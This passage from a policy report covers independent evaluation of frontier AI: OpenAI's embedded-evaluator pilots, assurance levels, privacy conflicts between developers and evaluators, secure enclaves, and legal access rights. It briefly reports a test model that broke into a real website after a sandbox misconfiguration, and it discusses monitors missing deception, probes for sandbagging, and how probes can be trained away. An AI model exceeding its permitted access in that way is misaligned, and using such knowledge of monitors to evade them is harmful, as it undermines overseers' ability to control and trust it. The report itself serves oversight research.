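| Goodfire | Alignment during training runs | Model internals | Its own platform for analysing internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, monitoring records | Its own searches and experiments |
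| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, past transcripts, safety case documents | Some of its own tools and tests |

This is much more access than an outsider gets through a public interface. METR can use incident records that outsiders normally lack to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. Goodfire's terms come closest to the access needed to run a probe or a sparse autoencoder. But the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

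### What embedded evaluators may publish

Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that a monitor missed most of such a model's deception, its public report would have to leave this out, and other evaluators might go on trusting similar monitors. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management would see them.

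Apollo's terms also allow redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Its evaluators can't publish what they learn in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to discuss working conditions as essential. Transluce will similarly report which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined, so readers can distinguish a search that found nothing from one that OpenAI prevented.

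Critics say the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the access is narrow and excludes OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

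The restrictions on conversations with employees matter for testing tools as well as judging the company. Logs contain the incidents that OpenAI's monitors flagged, but an employee may remember one the monitors missed. Such incidents are especially useful for measuring a detector's miss rate.

### Assurance levels

An audit's conclusions depend on the access the auditors had. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The third column of the table applies these levels to safety tools, and the costs are the paper's loose estimates.

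| Level | Typical access to the model | What an auditor could do with a detector | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Interface to several versions, reasoning text, word probabilities, safety filters on or off | Check text monitors, guards and attack generators | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, past incidents | Probably fit and check a probe, if activations are included | $1 million or more |
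| AAL-3, several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Fit any tool and recheck it after updates | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, continuous | As AAL-3, with inspection of weights, hardware and deployment settings | The same, even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor can turn off the safety filters, which is especially useful because the filters hide many of the harmful answers needed to test a guard. The auditor could also run the same tests on several versions of the model to see whether a monitor's error rates change. But the auditor can't use a probe, because AAL-1 doesn't give access to the model's activations.

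Auditors at AAL-3 could fit a probe, but it is less clear whether auditors at AAL-2 could. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to use model internals when they investigate sandbagging, which suggests they would have the access to do so. However, "grey-box" can mean access to only some internals, so an auditor who needs activations from particular layers should have that access written into the contract.

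Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. If developers went no further, auditors could check text-based tools everywhere but could use probes at only a few companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, the last two only with large investments. OpenAI's pilots don't fit a single level. Access to training data and checkpoints goes beyond AAL-1, but Transluce's six weeks is an AAL-1 timescale, and none of the four has the authority to examine whatever it wants, as an AAL-3 auditor would.

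A higher level also protects against testing the wrong model. A developer may have research models, previews for partners and fine-tuned versions for individual customers. An auditor could validate a monitor on the flagship model and miss that it fails on a riskier internal one, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. At AAL-2, auditors would develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to confirm that the public gets the same model they tested.

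### The mutual privacy problem

Developers have good reasons to withhold activations and weights, which are expensive to produce and a target for theft. Evaluators also have reasons to keep their test cases and probes private. Test cases that a developer sees may end up in its training data. A developer that obtains an evaluator's deception probe could train its model until the probe stops firing, whether or not the model has become more honest.

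Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with four sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. For a probe, activations belong to the first overlap. The second is less obvious, because a developer has no direct need to read the evaluator's test cases. But it does want to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed rules and isn't trying to extract the model, and the easiest way to check is to watch everything the evaluator does.

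Outside evaluators usually test a model through the developer's interface, which mainly protects the developer. The developer can log every prompt, and an evaluator can't easily verify a promise not to. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

An AI developer could supply one version of a system for a test and release another. Bucknall and colleagues compare this danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some of the company's cars had software that detected official tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls properly only then. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

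Letting developers see the tests could also help evaluators. After METR's predecessor audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could provide much of that help by giving evaluators more information about the model. The evaluators might have to rediscover things the developer already knows, but they would keep their independence.

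### Technical remedies

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The developer and the evaluator first agree on a program and on what it may output. The chip then signs a record of the program it has loaded, which both can check. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the tests, both encrypted, and only the agreed results come out. An enclave could fit a probe this way and return its error rates without showing the evaluator the activations or the developer the labelled transcripts.

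OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested secure enclaves with Anthropic and UK AISI on NVIDIA H100 processors. Brundage and colleagues report that the tests involved only small models that weren't in production. According to Bucknall and colleagues, evaluators could run only benchmarks in an early demonstration, which also revealed the model's architecture to them. Enclaves are a promising way to protect both the developer and the evaluator, but nobody has shown that they can support a full investigation of a frontier model's internals.

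Cryptographers have proposed zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a result came from a particular model without revealing the weights. The two auditing proposals that Bucknall and colleagues discuss assume that the developer can see the whole audit, so they protect the developer but not the evaluator. A trusted intermediary could see everything and pass on only the conclusions. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the same organisation. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also look for ways to protect both evaluators and developers in remote evaluations.

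Working on the developer's premises is currently the most practical option, and it protects the weights well. It does less to protect Transluce's tests, because Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. Brundage and colleagues argue that a secure testing environment should also prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

### Getting tools to evaluators

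A developer could give evaluators its trained tools. This is quick and lets evaluators look for the tools' blind spots, as METR did when it stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's call for outsiders to test its safeguards supports such sharing. But a shared probe is of little direct use on an unrelated company's model, and a shared monitor can pass on its developer's blind spots. The developer may also have trained its model against the same tool. Leaks are another risk, because details of safeguards help attackers evade them, and a stolen attack generator could be used immediately.

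Labelled data would be more useful for work across developers, because an evaluator can refit a probe on any model whose activations it can collect. Records of real incidents would be especially useful. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to receive information about past incidents and parts of the training data. But these records may contain customers' personal data or trade secrets, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that privacy law may restrict sharing them. A developer could also leave out its most embarrassing cases. Even with complete records, an evaluator would still need examples from the model under test.

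The developer could instead run the evaluators' tools itself. Trask and colleagues (2023), discussed by Bucknall and colleagues, suggest an interface through which evaluators submit code for the developer to approve and run. The weights stay with the developer, but the developer sees the evaluators' methods, and the evaluators have to trust the reported results.

A developer that runs an evaluator's linear probes and returns only the scores can still reveal the model's activations. Running one probe on 1,000 transcripts releases 1,000 numbers, compared with about four million if the developer released an averaged activation of 4,096 numbers for each transcript. But each score is a linear equation in the activation, so an evaluator who submits 4,096 linearly independent probes for the same transcript can recover its activation exactly. To prevent this, the developer would need to limit the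 number of probes or round the scores.

Developers, governments or charities could fund independent tools built on many companies' models. Apollo Research argues that detecting scheming is a specialised skill that doesn't help companies compete, so outside evaluators can pool it and apply it at several developers. This works only if outside assessment becomes normal and isn't limited to one cooperative company. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, also sees value in outsiders using different methods from the developer's, because this tests whether the developer's conclusions hold up. Brundage and colleagues want charities, governments and developers to invest in better auditing methods.

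Tools from independent evaluators would not be tuned to one developer's model, provided the evaluators get enough access. Without closed models' activations, they could train and test probes only on open-weight models. An evaluator that depends on a developer's payments also has a reason to please that developer. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal reflects well on Goodfire, but a possible sale would give any evaluator a strong interest in staying on good terms with the potential buyer.

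Giving more outsiders access also creates more places where something can go wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI described a hacking test by the security company Irregular in which models were supposed to be cut off from the internet. A configuration mistake left them connected, and one model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's. An evaluator with several developers' models would need especially good security.

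Attack generators and monitors can be independent of the developer because they need only text. For probes, the most practical arrangement at present is for evaluators to bring their own examples and fitting procedure and work inside the developer's secure environment. This keeps the choice of labels independent of the developer, but it exposes some of the evaluators' methods until enclaves can handle large models.

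### Who can require access

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, as Bucknall and colleagues note. The article gives no right of access to evaluators the Commission hasn't appointed, and it doesn't guarantee access to the activations needed to fit a probe.

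The American system relies heavily on agreements with companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements as voluntary. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but gives them no right of access. The Trump administration has since drawn up a framework for reviewing models. It was still unpublished in mid-October 2026, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear even which models the framework covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the government should require verifiable evidence instead of relying on "institutional faith".

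Voluntary access can disappear quickly, as the UK found in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had checked them. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

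The US reversed its request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). The institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in November (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).
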